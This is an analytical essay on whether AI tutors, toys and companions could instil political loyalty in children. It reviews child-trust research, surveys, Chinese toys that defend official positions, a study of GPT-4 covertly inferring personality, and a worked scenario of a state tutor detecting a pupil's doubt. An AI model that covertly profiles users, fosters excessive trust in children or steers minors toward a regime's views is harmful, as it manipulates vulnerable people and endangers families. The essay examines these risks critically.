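Changing someone's view of a tax is easier than convincing them that a party deserves to rule, because views on a single policy are often loosely held, while loyalty to a regime depends on how a person has fared under it. China's new politics textbooks changed students' trust in officials only modestly, but the change was still visible several years after they left school. No experiment on AI persuasion has followed people for that long, or until something in their own lives contradicted the AI's messages.

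## AI tutors and companions in childhood

Many children talk to AI models every week without anyone asking them to, unlike the adults who were paid to take part in the persuasion experiments. Children mostly want help with homework or something fun to do, so if these systems shape their political values, it is probably more through trust and habit than through argument.

### How many children use AI, and for what

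The newest large survey is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. Of the 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026, 86 percent used AI and 24 percent used it every day. Those figures include the AI summaries above search results, which a child may read without choosing to. Sixty-seven percent had used a chatbot, including 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds, and 38 percent had used a learning tool such as the AI tutor Khanmigo.

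Among the children who used AI, 85 percent used it for schoolwork, and 21 percent did so daily. About 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, though only 5 percent did so daily.

Most American teenagers have apparently tried something like an AI companion, but far fewer confide in one. Estimates of use depend heavily on the definition. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and that 52 percent did so at least a few times a month. Its definition excluded homework helpers but included ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion. Thirteen percent used companions daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked about particular activities instead, and 12 percent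 of teenagers said they had got emotional support from a chatbot. Courthouse News reports that in the same survey, 16 percent used chatbots for casual conversation and 19 percent for news.

British figures are similar. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 percent of children aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots and 35 percent said chatting with one felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, half said so.

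Children in these countries can choose between competing systems. If a state issued one tutor to every pupil, more children would use it, but their use would be weaker evidence of whether they liked or trusted it.

### Do children believe machines over people?

Psychologists have had children choose whether to believe a machine or a person, to test whether a machine can earn trust by being right, as a teacher can.

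Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristin Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person naming objects. The children mostly believed whichever one had named familiar objects correctly. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. They also tended to think the person's mistakes were deliberate, but not the robot's. An AI tutor that gets something wrong may therefore lose less goodwill than a teacher would.

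Very young children also seem to forgive mistakes more readily in people than in robots. In a study of children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore, Xiaoqian Li and Quin Yow (2023) found that the younger ones were more willing to believe a person who had been wrong before than a robot that had, while the older ones treated the two alike.

Older children sometimes repeat a machine's wrong answer even when they can see the right one. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked children aged 7 to 9 to match lines by length. Alone, the children got 87 percent right. In a room with three small robots that sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, they got 75 percent right, and about three quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults did not conform to the robots. Most of the children's answers were still correct, but a child has much less evidence for judging an answer when the question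 is whether a party deserves to rule.

Children also prefer different sources for different kinds of information. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch (2022) found that school-age children tended to prefer a voice assistant for facts and a human for personal information. A regime would therefore want children to see its legitimacy as a fact. If they come to see politics as a matter of whom to trust or what is fair, a tutor's accuracy in chemistry may do less to make them believe it about politics.

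All these experiments lasted minutes, and most compared the machine with a human stranger. The robots and voice assistants they used could not converse as well as current chatbots. Children may trust chatbots more than they should, since only 35 percent of those in the 2026 American survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

### Affection for a machine

Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that staff controlled from out of sight. At the end, an experimenter shut the robot in a closet while it protested. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend, and just over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to hold these views.

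Companies now build toys to encourage such feelings. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), which describes tests of three AI toys, reports that such toys may tell children they "love" them and bring up past conversations. Some toys do this poorly. When a five-year-old in a Cambridge University study told the toy Gabbo "I love you", it reminded the child to follow the guidelines, according to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*.

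A child's affection for an AI companion matters here only if it makes the child more likely to believe what the companion says. Research on mothers offers some evidence that it could. Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues (2009) tested 147 children whose attachment to their mothers had been assessed in infancy. At four and five, the children saw pictures of animals that looked like a mixture of two species, and heard their mother and a stranger give each animal different names. Securely attached children sided with their mothers when the picture fitted both answers equally well, but sided with the stranger when it clearly favoured the stranger's answer.

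If attachment to a machine works the same way, an AI companion would have the most influence where a child cannot see the evidence, as with most political doctrine. But that experiment did not study attachment to machines, which may work differently because a mother also feeds, disciplines and cares for her child over many years.

### Examples, availability and displaced company

An AI tutor with information about a pupil can choose stories to suit her. Experiments with ordinary stories suggest that the details of a story affect how children respond to it. Kang Lee and colleagues (2014) told children aged 3 to 7 not to peek at a toy, left the room, and later asked whether they had peeked. Children were more likely to confess if they had just heard how the young George Washington won praise for admitting he had cut down a cherry tree. Hearing "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which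 liars suffer, made no difference.

Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea (2018) read 4- to 6-year-olds a story about sharing. The children gave away more stickers afterwards if the characters were human, but not if they were animals dressed as people. An AI tutor could put a girl of the pupil's age, from the pupil's town, into every story about the Party's founders. However, both experiments measured behaviour straight after the story, and telling a lie about a toy is very different from lifelong loyalty. Personalization also added little in the experiments on adults.

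An AI companion can also be available when no teacher is. A teacher usually leaves a child's life after a year or two, whereas a companion could stay until adulthood and remember everything. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a natural end to such relationships as a possible source of harm, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. In the 2026 American survey, 42 percent of children who used AI every day said that going a month without it would be hard. This is only weak evidence of influence, because a child can need AI for homework without sharing its opinions.

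Time with a machine may also replace time with people who would have said something different. Mary Brushe and colleagues (2024) recorded the speech around toddlers in 220 Australian families for a day every six months. At age three, each extra minute of screen time was associated with about seven fewer words from adults. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. Some of the studies found that pupils began asking the AI instead of classmates, and that quiet pupils asked their teachers even less than before.

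Neugnot-Cerioli argues that teenagers need disagreements and embarrassments among their peers because these teach them to revise their beliefs. AI systems tend to be agreeable, so a generation that grows up with them might get less practice at arguing, which a regime might welcome. However, twentieth-century regimes relied on peers to enforce conformity, for example when only one child in a class had no red neckerchief. Children who spend their evenings alone with an AI companion are harder for other children to shame.

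Surveys can't establish how much AI replaces human company. In the American survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. But this may be because lonely children turn to AI more often.

### Thirty days with simulated children

Researchers cannot ethically give children a harmful companion as an experiment, so *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the children. The study tested six models as companions to simulated users aged 3 to 29. Each of the 432 trials covered 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. Each simulated user had one of three levels of psychological vulnerability. After each day, another model adjusted the user's psychological state, including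 traits such as separation anxiety, and the companion received selected memories of earlier days. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the companion's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

The companions were weakest at keeping users from trusting them too much, with an average score of about 2.6. With simulated children aged 3 to 6, they scored about 2.2 on avoiding excessive authority, and every model did poorly on this measure even with the least vulnerable children. The companions were better at supporting parents' authority, though a state could train them to undermine it.

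Shen and colleagues also argue that short tests make companions look safer than they are. They counted a trial as holding its level on day *t* if

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} s_\tau \ge s_1$$

where $s_\tau$ is the safety score on day τ. By day 30, between 38 and 56 percent of trials still met this test, depending on the model. On presenting adolescents with a range of viewpoints, a third did. But the measure exaggerates the decline. A companion that scores 4 on the first day and 3 on a single later day can never meet the test again, even if every other score is perfect.

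The bigger problem is that the simulation tests only the companions. GPT-4o played the youngest children, so a simulated four-year-old's growing dependence is only a language model's prediction of how a four-year-old would behave. Three experts rescored 100 episodes and agreed substantially with GPT-4.1, but they were checking its scores for the replies, which doesn't show whether real children would react the same way. A real child might lose interest by the fourth day. The simulation also did not measure political beliefs.

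### Toys that repeat the official line

In December 2025 NBC News tested five AI toys. The political answers in its report, *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, came from one toy, Miiloo, which the Chinese company Miriat makes and Amazon sold to foreign customers. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. When asked why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, it called the question disrespectful. Miiloo gave such answers only some of the time.

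China Media Project, a research group, found better evidence of how toys acquire such answers. It obtained records of the makers' own tests of Talking Tom, an AI toy cat sold in China. Testers told the cat several times that Xi was autocratic. In one reply, it said he was "deeply loved by the people", listed his achievements and suggested talking about something happier. It did not reply to a question about Tiananmen. In another test, the model wrote an answer about Taiwanese separatists, but the toy did not say it aloud.

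The toymaker tested the finished cat even though the company that supplied its language model had apparently already registered the model with the Chinese regulator. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) cites a report that about 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China, so such rules could affect many children. But in both cases reporters and company staff asked the questions, and few small children ask about Taiwan's status. The examples show how the toys defended the official position when someone raised it, but not how they would teach it to a child who hadn't asked. A child who calls Xi autocratic has probably heard it at home, and the cat's scolding may teach her to keep quiet more than it changes her mind.

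### Four thousand hours

An hour a day with an AI tutor or companion from a child's sixth birthday to her eighteenth comes to

$$1 \times 365 \times 12 = 4{,}380 \text{ hours}$$

A 45-minute politics lesson every week, for 40 school weeks a year, comes to

$$0.75 \times 40 \times 12 = 360 \text{ hours}$$

A child could plausibly spend an hour a day with an AI companion. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some AI toys include 30 free hours a month, or about an hour a day.

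The tutor therefore has about twelve times as much time as the weekly politics lesson, but it would spend most of that time on fractions and spelling. It would have to spend more than 8 percent of its time on politics to exceed the lesson. A state could reach that share by including the Party in arithmetic problems, but this might bore the pupils.

Hours are a poor measure of influence. East Germans watched West German television for years without turning against their government because of it, while students in Beijing changed their views after reading foreign news for a few minutes a week. The effect depended on what they watched or read and whether it was new to them. The child's age matters too. In the American voting model, a political event at 18 has far more influence than one at 7, so the hours a young child spends with a tutor may have little lasting effect. After hundreds of lessons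 on the same doctrine, each new one also probably adds less than the first few did.

### Could an AI companion outweigh parents?

Children still prefer people for most things. The American survey asked whom they would turn to first on four subjects, with these results in percent.

| Subject | Trusted adult | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58 | 23 |
| Health or body | 73 | 12 |
| Decisions about the future | 75 | 5 |
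| Feelings or personal problems | 56 | 5 |

Another 32 percent would take their feelings to a friend first. Older children are less likely to turn to an adult first, and 38 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork. Parents also reach a child years before any tutor does, and they decide whether a toy stays switched on.

But parents can only counter the AI influence they know about. About 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, while 51 percent of parents think their teenager does, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Only a third of children told a trusted adult when a chatbot showed them something they thought unsuitable. Parents who hide their political doubts from a young child would also leave the tutor's lessons unchallenged.

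Adolescents may resist a tutor because adults approve of it. Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2016) gave some American eighth-graders an article exposing how food companies manipulate people into eating junk food, and gave others ordinary health advice. The next day, those who read the exposé chose healthier snacks at school. Teenagers might rebel in the same way if they discovered that a ministry was manipulating them through their tutor. But the adults running the study got the behaviour they wanted by giving teenagers someone else to defy. Mao did this on a far larger scale with the Red Guards, and an AI companion could present loyalty to the regime as defiance of foreign manipulators.

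Teenagers can also use a tutor without taking in what it writes. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70 percent of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two thirds of those let it do some of their thinking. A pupil who has the state's tutor write her essay on the Party's achievements may hand it in unread. But the experiment with opinionated writing assistants suggests that some of the essay's content would influence her if she worked on the text herself.

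Given a choice, children also seem to prefer general chatbots to educational ones. Among American children who used AI, 40 percent said they used ChatGPT most, compared with 4 percent for educational tools, including their school's own. This may be because general chatbots are more useful, but a state still could not count on children confiding in its tutor. The state may also not want them to confide in commercial companions, which China has already restricted for minors.

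None of these surveys, experiments and toy tests tracked children's political values as they grew up with AI. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey regularly, but with new groups of children each time, so it will not show how any one child changes. Researchers would need to follow the same children into adulthood and compare them with similar children who used AI less or a different system. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 will not turn 18 until 2034.

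## Detecting and answering doubt in individual students

Unlike a textbook, an AI tutor could record a pupil's questions, estimate whether she doubts the doctrine, choose a reply, observe what she does next and adjust. Most of the persuasion experiments tested only the effect of the reply.

### An invented pupil and a banned event

The following example is invented. Mei is 15 and lives in a one-party state that has given every pupil an AI tutor. Before she was born, soldiers in her city shot striking dockworkers, and the government bans any mention of the shooting. Her grandfather was there. While doing her history homework, she asks the tutor why her textbook leaves out the strike.

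The AI tutor records the student's question, along with the time and all her earlier questions. A human teacher might forget the question by morning or decide not to report it.

It then estimates why she asked. Suppose 5 percent of pupils are disaffected, and disaffected pupils are six times as likely as others to ask about the strike. The odds that Mei is disaffected rise from 1:19 to 6:19, or a probability of 24 percent. She is still more likely to be a loyal pupil curious about something her grandfather said.

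Next it chooses a reply. It could refuse to answer, blame foreign agents for the shooting, or admit that officials made mistakes and add that the Party has corrected them. It could also ask where she heard about the strike. Her answer would improve its estimate, but the question might frighten her, because answering honestly would incriminate her grandfather.

Suppose the AI tutor admits some mistakes, and Mei types "OK, thanks" and goes back to her homework. She may be satisfied, or she may have realized that she shouldn't have asked. The tutor can look for further evidence in her next essay, but she may be careful there too.

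Finally, the tutor adjusts its replies to the pupil, and might give Mei more statistics if she seems to respond to them. The ministry could also compare replies across all the pupils who asked about the strike and adopt the one that led the fewest to ask again. But pupils stop asking when they are frightened as well as when they are convinced, so the ministry might choose the most intimidating reply.

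The reward model in the 2025 British persuasion study already chose replies by their predicted effect, but it learned from adults who had little reason to lie about their opinions. A state would have to train its tutor on answers from pupils who know that the government runs the tutor and so may hide their doubts.

### A proposal and a criticism from China

Wang Shuai proposed several parts of this loop in *思政课需要怎样的“AI教师”* (What kind of "AI teacher" do political education courses need?), published in China Education Daily on 17 November 2026. Before class, AI would collect students' questions and profile what each one understands, and the teacher would use the profiles to plan lessons. After class, AI would mark the homework and recommend further material, while the teacher gave one-to-one counselling to students whose thinking deviates.

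Wang also writes that students like to express themselves anonymously and often avoid discussing their doubts with teachers face to face. Talking with an AI could give them a low-pressure way to open up, and algorithms could then guide different groups of students differently. This would reach more students than teachers can talk to in person.

The article is the opinion of one academic, Wang, who teaches at the School of Marxism of Guizhou Institute of Technology, and it mainly concerns universities. He does not say whether teachers would see what students tell the AI. If teachers could see the conversations, the students would not be anonymous, and the first one called in for counselling could warn the rest. Otherwise, the conversations could not help teachers find the students they are supposed to counsel.

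Yan Ruifeng, another scholar of Marxism, had already raised doubts about this kind of monitoring in *Ethical Risks and Mitigation Paths of Generative AI* (2025). Yan describes a system that uses students' facial expressions to judge how far they agree with a political position, and objects that the system merely assumes a strong link between biological signals and values. Yan also warns that students who know a platform is scoring them may fake emotional reactions, interact more than they want to, and treat moral reflection as "matching the standard answer".

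Yan gives no measurements of how often this happens and doesn't object to political education itself. The article says AI systems should follow the official ideology under the Party's absolute leadership. It also recommends using emotion recognition throughout the interaction to keep students from becoming emotionally detached, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier criticism.

### Inferring political attitudes from text

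In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a small open model to guess whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written online. They used 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a partisan forum. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

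GPT-4o scored only 0.65 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.62 on single texts from Reddit. It did better when Lee and colleagues combined the texts on which it was most confident for each person. This raised its score from 0.61 to 0.80 on Reddit comments from forums that were not about politics, but only to 0.69 on Debate.org. A tutor would have years of a pupil's writing to combine, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

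But everyone in the study had openly chosen a side, and the model only had to identify which one. The study didn't test whether the model could recognize people who had no political views or who pretended to hold the opposite ones. Lee and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other languages and political systems.

A tutor could also draw information out of students. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 American adults chat with GPT-4 and then fill in a personality questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire at .44 on average when it was told to assess people's personalities without letting them notice, and at .12 when it acted as a helpful assistant. People found the covert assessment no less pleasant or natural than a chat in which the model was getting to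 know them. A correlation of .44 accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between people, and these participants had little reason to hide their personalities.

Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. If *p* is the share of pupils who are disaffected, *s* the share of those pupils it flags, and *f* the share of loyal pupils it flags by mistake, then

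$$\text{share of flagged pupils who are disaffected} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 pupils, with an invented detector that is right about 80 percent of each group.

| Disaffected pupils | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

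The closer a regime comes to achieving the strong claim, the fewer pupils are disaffected, and the less likely it is that a flagged pupil is one of them. If 100 pupils were disaffected, teachers would have to counsel about 25 loyal pupils for each disaffected one they found, and they would still miss 20 of the 100.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the same argument about police surveillance. If a population of a million includes ten real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will wrongly flag thousands of people. They argue that a ruler must either accept these errors and anger innocent people, or make the system less sensitive and miss real opponents.

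The dilemma is milder for a tutor than for the police, since a wrongly flagged pupil might only get a friendly explanation she didn't need. A regime could avoid having to detect doubt by giving every pupil the explanation. But most of Mei's classmates may never have heard of the strike, and a tutor that defended the government's conduct to all of them would reveal it to them.

### Do people tell machines more?

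Wang's proposal assumes that students will tell a machine what they would not tell a teacher. Some evidence supports this. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person was. In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, young adults often said they could speak to an AI without fear of judgement. One 23-year-old woman said that with a human she "probably would be more conservative".

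By contrast, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots and wrote more to the one introduced as a human research assistant, although most suspected that it was also a chatbot. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, said his earlier work had also found that people disclose more to a human at a first meeting.

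People may choose much the same topics whether they are talking to a human or a machine. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) covers three experiments, in which 26, 27 and 61 people answered personal questions from a human, a robot and a voice assistant. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that a similar comparison found no significant difference in the topics people chose.

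A pupil with something to hide may care more about whether an AI tutor remembers what she says. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared a chatbot that promised to remember its users with one that said it would forget them. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the chatbot that would forget. The difference disappeared if they had first talked about hobbies. *Talking surveys* cites a review of earlier research in which people also disclosed more as their bond with an artificial agent grew. A tutor that had helped Mei with spelling for years might therefore overcome her initial caution.

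The state could also promise to forget what students say but keep the record anyway. Cox and colleagues did log the conversations for technical reasons, though they did not read them.

None of these experiments involved a secret that could get anyone punished. An embarrassing subject can be easier to discuss with a machine because it won't laugh or gossip. But a pupil who is afraid of the authorities may find a machine more threatening than a sympathetic teacher, since the teacher can choose not to report what the pupil said.

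### Reading faces in the classroom

Cameras would give the tutor another source of information. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* describes a primary school in Chengdu that records pupils' expressions and behaviour to measure their attention, and another in Beijing that monitors pupils' emotional states. The examples come from promotional descriptions, and ChinaTalk thinks classroom equipment has not yet reached "panopticon levels".

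It is hard even to tell from a pupil's face what she feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on adults and found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. In *Children's expressed emotions during playful learning games* (2024), three educators agreed that someone who knows a child is best placed to judge the child's emotions. Two of them had difficulty judging confusion and frustration, which can look alike. *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) notes that a model trained on Asian students may perform poorly on Western ones.

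Political doubt is even harder to detect, because no facial expression is specific to it. If Mei frowns during a lesson about the Party's founding, she may disbelieve the lesson or have a headache.

### Pupils who know the tutor is recording them

The main weakness of the loop is that observation changes what people say. Once pupils learn that the tutor keeps a record, disaffected pupils have a reason to hide their views and write the expected answers, which is a form of preference falsification. The tutor would then record their caution as successful persuasion and adjust its later replies on that basis.

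Field evidence shows that adults change their behaviour even when the risk is small. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) recounts that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after news reports in June 2013 revealed large-scale internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It also cites a study in which personal legal threats and certain surveillance led to more self-censorship than the existence of a relevant law did.

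In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed Americans a fictional Facebook post about air strikes and reminded some that the government might be monitoring them. Among those who saw the reminder and considered surveillance necessary, people who thought their opinion was unpopular were less willing to express it. Monitoring by an AI tutor could therefore silence even pupils who don't resent it.

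*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* also includes a mathematical model of how people decide whether to speak. Under perfect surveillance, their decision depends only on how bold they are, regardless of how strongly they disagree. If pupils behaved this way, a tutor that recorded everything would be better at identifying bold pupils than disaffected ones.

None of this evidence comes from classrooms, and children may take longer than adults to learn what is safe to say. But they do learn. East German apprentices, for example, hid their opinions to get good marks.

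Research on censorship suggests that the damage self-censorship does to AI training data is hard to repair. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* uses an experiment and Chinese censorship data to show that AI becomes less accurate at spotting forbidden content as repression increases, especially in political crises, because people who censor themselves leave fewer examples for it to learn from. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), adding more censored data to Yang's simulations barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that foreign posts are only partly useful, because people inside China use coded language that may not appear on Western platforms.

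School staff could distort the data too. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials suppress or inflate alerts depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. A head teacher whose career depended on having few deviating pupils would have a similar reason to explain away the tutor's warnings.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a tutor doesn't need pupils to be frank. Mei can avoid asking about the strike, but she may not know which of her other habits give her away. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more confident about people's politics when they mentioned things like Tesla or Taylor Swift. It still performed well after the researchers filtered out political content more strictly. A pupil would have to disguise her writing on every subject for years to defeat this method.

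The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the same study suggests its limits. GPT-4o did best on subjects close to politics, such as religion and economics, where a cautious pupil would already be careful about what she said. It did worse on sport, music, fashion and films. It also relied on clues from a country where two parties compete openly and their supporters have developed different tastes in public. Disaffected people in a closed society may have no shared tastes for a model to find. To discover any, the state would need examples of pupils it knew to be disaffected, and the easiest to identify would be those who had not hidden it.

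Unlike older students, young children have not yet learned what to hide, and a six-year-old may repeat to her tutor what her grandfather said at dinner. A tutor that records everything would give parents who doubt the ideology even more reason to keep quiet at home, so it could weaken the family's influence without changing anyone's mind.

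## State programmes that use AI for ideological education

The Chinese government says it wants to use AI to help teach ideological and political education (*sizheng*), the compulsory lessons in Communist Party doctrine and values given in China's schools and universities. El Salvador, Estonia and the United States are also encouraging AI in schools, but teaching doctrine is not a stated aim of their programmes.

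### The "AI + Education" plan

The main document is the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued in April. It has 16 items and a target date of 2030. Items 6 and 10 name ideological and political education, and items 12 and 16 cover tools that could support it.

| Item | What officials want | Possible use in political education |
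|---|---|---|
| 6 | Learning companions, large models for ideological and political education, and digital records of students | A tutor that teaches doctrine and knows the pupil's history |
| 10 | National collections of training text, some of it for political education, and state-organized models with stronger "value alignment" | Control over what the tutor learns |
| 12 | Profiles of students built from large amounts of data | Choosing material for each pupil |
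| 16 | Security reviews of what education models generate | Blocking unapproved answers |

Under item 6, political education should become immersive and "available at all times". A chatbot on a pupil's tablet could achieve that, unlike a weekly lesson.

The plan borrows the term "value alignment" from AI safety research without defining it. Wang Shuai, who proposed using AI to help teachers find students who need counselling, thinks a political education model needs the core socialist values built into its algorithms. That is his own view, but the ministry probably means something similar by the term, because Chinese regulations already require generative AI services to uphold those values.

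The plan includes most of the components of a tutor that could detect and respond to doubt, but officials do not propose combining them for that purpose. They want schools to use student records to adapt lessons to pupils' abilities and interests, and profiles to choose learning materials. The plan does not require schools to record political opinions. But item 8 calls for tools that evaluate students throughout their schooling, including in moral education, which in China covers political attitudes as well as good behaviour. A local official could therefore add political attitudes to a pupil's record without going beyond the plan.

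Most of the plan has little to do with ideology. Officials want courses about AI in every school, better trained teachers, faster marking, and help for graduates looking for work. They also want to give rural schools access to better teaching and disabled pupils devices that help them learn. They worry about cheating, leaks of private information and exhausting competition over exams. The plan sets no separate budget or deadline for the political education models.

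Global Times' *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects* reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, later issued an education outline for 2026 to 2030 that calls for AI education at every stage of schooling. As in earlier policy, the stated aim is to teach pupils to understand and use AI. The Party may well care about both skills and loyalty, but schools have limited time, and skills are easier to test than loyalty.

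### What younger pupils may use

A year before the plan, a committee of the Chinese Ministry of Education issued advice for schools, the *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025). The guide bars primary pupils from using open-ended AI content generation on their own, but their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Middle-school pupils may examine the logic of what AI produces, and high-school pupils may explore how the technology works.

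An hour a day of free conversation with a chatbot from age six to eighteen would total about 4,000 hours. Pupils who followed the guide would have far fewer, because primary school takes up about half of those years.

The guide has less force at home. Reuters interviewed a Beijing mother for *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, an investigation published in November 2026. She teaches her 11-year-old daughter to use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao under close supervision. The girl must spend 15 minutes on a difficult maths problem before asking for help.

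The guide contains little political content. The committee suggests picture books in which younger children can talk with virtual characters drawn from traditional culture and "revolutionary culture", the official term for the Party's heroic history. The committee also wants AI content to be "correct in direction" and tells local education departments to keep a whitelist of tools for schools.

Some of the guide's advice would make an AI tutor less powerful. Teachers may not let AI replace their teaching or use it directly to answer pupils' questions. Pupils should keep personal details out of AI tools, think critically about the answers, and consult good textbooks before relying on AI for information. But pupils may also confide in an AI assistant about distress, with guidance from teachers and parents, which is hard to do without revealing personal details.

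The 2026 plan is less cautious. It promotes automated question answering and tutoring, and calls for student records that would make the tutoring more personal. The two documents may reflect different priorities within the ministry, or officials may have become more confident in the technology. Schools could justify very different practices depending on which document they cite.

### Artificial Marx and virtual snow

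Universities have gone further than schools in using AI for political education. Jin Haotian (2026), a reporter for the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, visited several universities for *人工智能如何真正赋能思政课堂* (How AI can really improve political education classes). Some classes now have an "AI Marx" and an "AI Engels" that students can question and argue with.

At Ningbo University, about 50 students at a time can use virtual-reality headsets to join the Red Army as it climbs a snow-covered mountain on the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in 1934–35. They hear the wind and see soldiers slip and help one another up. Their teacher, Li Haoting, noticed some students hunching their shoulders as if they were cold, and the students were eager to talk about the experience afterwards. Other scenes show the site of the Party's first congress and a rocket launch.

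Li saw that the students were engaged, but a teacher watching a class can't see whether they have become more loyal to the Party. A student who shivers at a virtual blizzard may remember the soldiers' courage for years, or may remember only that the headset was fun.

The professors Jin interviewed are unimpressed by much of the AI that universities have installed. Yan Fangjie of East China Normal University says most of the uses are scattered and superficial. She says many of the chatbots do little more than look things up and cannot hold a deep conversation about ideas. Wang Zhen of Beijing Normal University finds that teachers have added AI tools to parts of their courses without integrating them deeply. Their criticism is more credible because they support political education and were speaking to a newspaper that also supports it.

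Jin also describes a lesson about a 1951 oil painting of the May Fourth Movement, the student protests of 1919. Hao Ran, who teaches at another university, asked her students which figure in the painting they would have been. One young man said he would have carried the flag. The class used digital materials, but the question came from Hao, and it would have worked with a printed copy of the painting.

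A chatbot that speaks as Marx also carries a risk for the Party, because Marx attacked press censorship in his journalism and wanted workers to organize. In 2018, students from Marxist societies at leading Chinese universities acted on the official doctrine by going to support workers who were trying to form a union at a factory in Shenzhen, and police detained many of the students. A chatbot that answered faithfully from Marx's writings could encourage more students to do the same, while one that avoided the subject would misrepresent him.

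### A debate with a known winner

Sun Haidong (2026), who teaches at Nankai University's School of Marxism, gives the most detailed account of AI in a political lesson. In *引导学生巧用AI，把“听讲”变成“探究”* (Guiding students to use AI well and turning listening into inquiry), he describes his lesson on why China chose Marxism. The textbook's answer is that history and the people chose it after other ideas had failed. In earlier years, students underlined that sentence and memorized it for the exam.

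Sun divided the class into groups and gave each a rival school of thought from the period, such as gradual reform or anarchism. Each group used AI to find its school's leading figures and arguments, then debated the other groups as followers of that school. The reformers struggled when another group asked whether China had time to wait. One group looked up extracts from original documents to defend its position, but decided that it would never have worked in China. Sun writes that by the end the students had reached the textbook's conclusion without him having to explain it.

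If this account is right, the lesson used AI differently from the persuasion experiments. The chatbot supplied arguments for the Party's old rivals rather than for the Party, and the students themselves dismissed those arguments. People may hold a conclusion more firmly if they think they reached it on their own, and students who have already rejected anarchism in class may be less interested when they meet it elsewhere.

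The students knew which side was supposed to win, so any who found the reformers convincing had good reason to keep quiet. One student told Sun after class that he finally understood the people's choice, but he may have been saying what his teacher wanted to hear. Sun tried this with a special class and reports his impressions. He did not ask the students anonymously what they thought, or compare them with a class that had only read the textbook.

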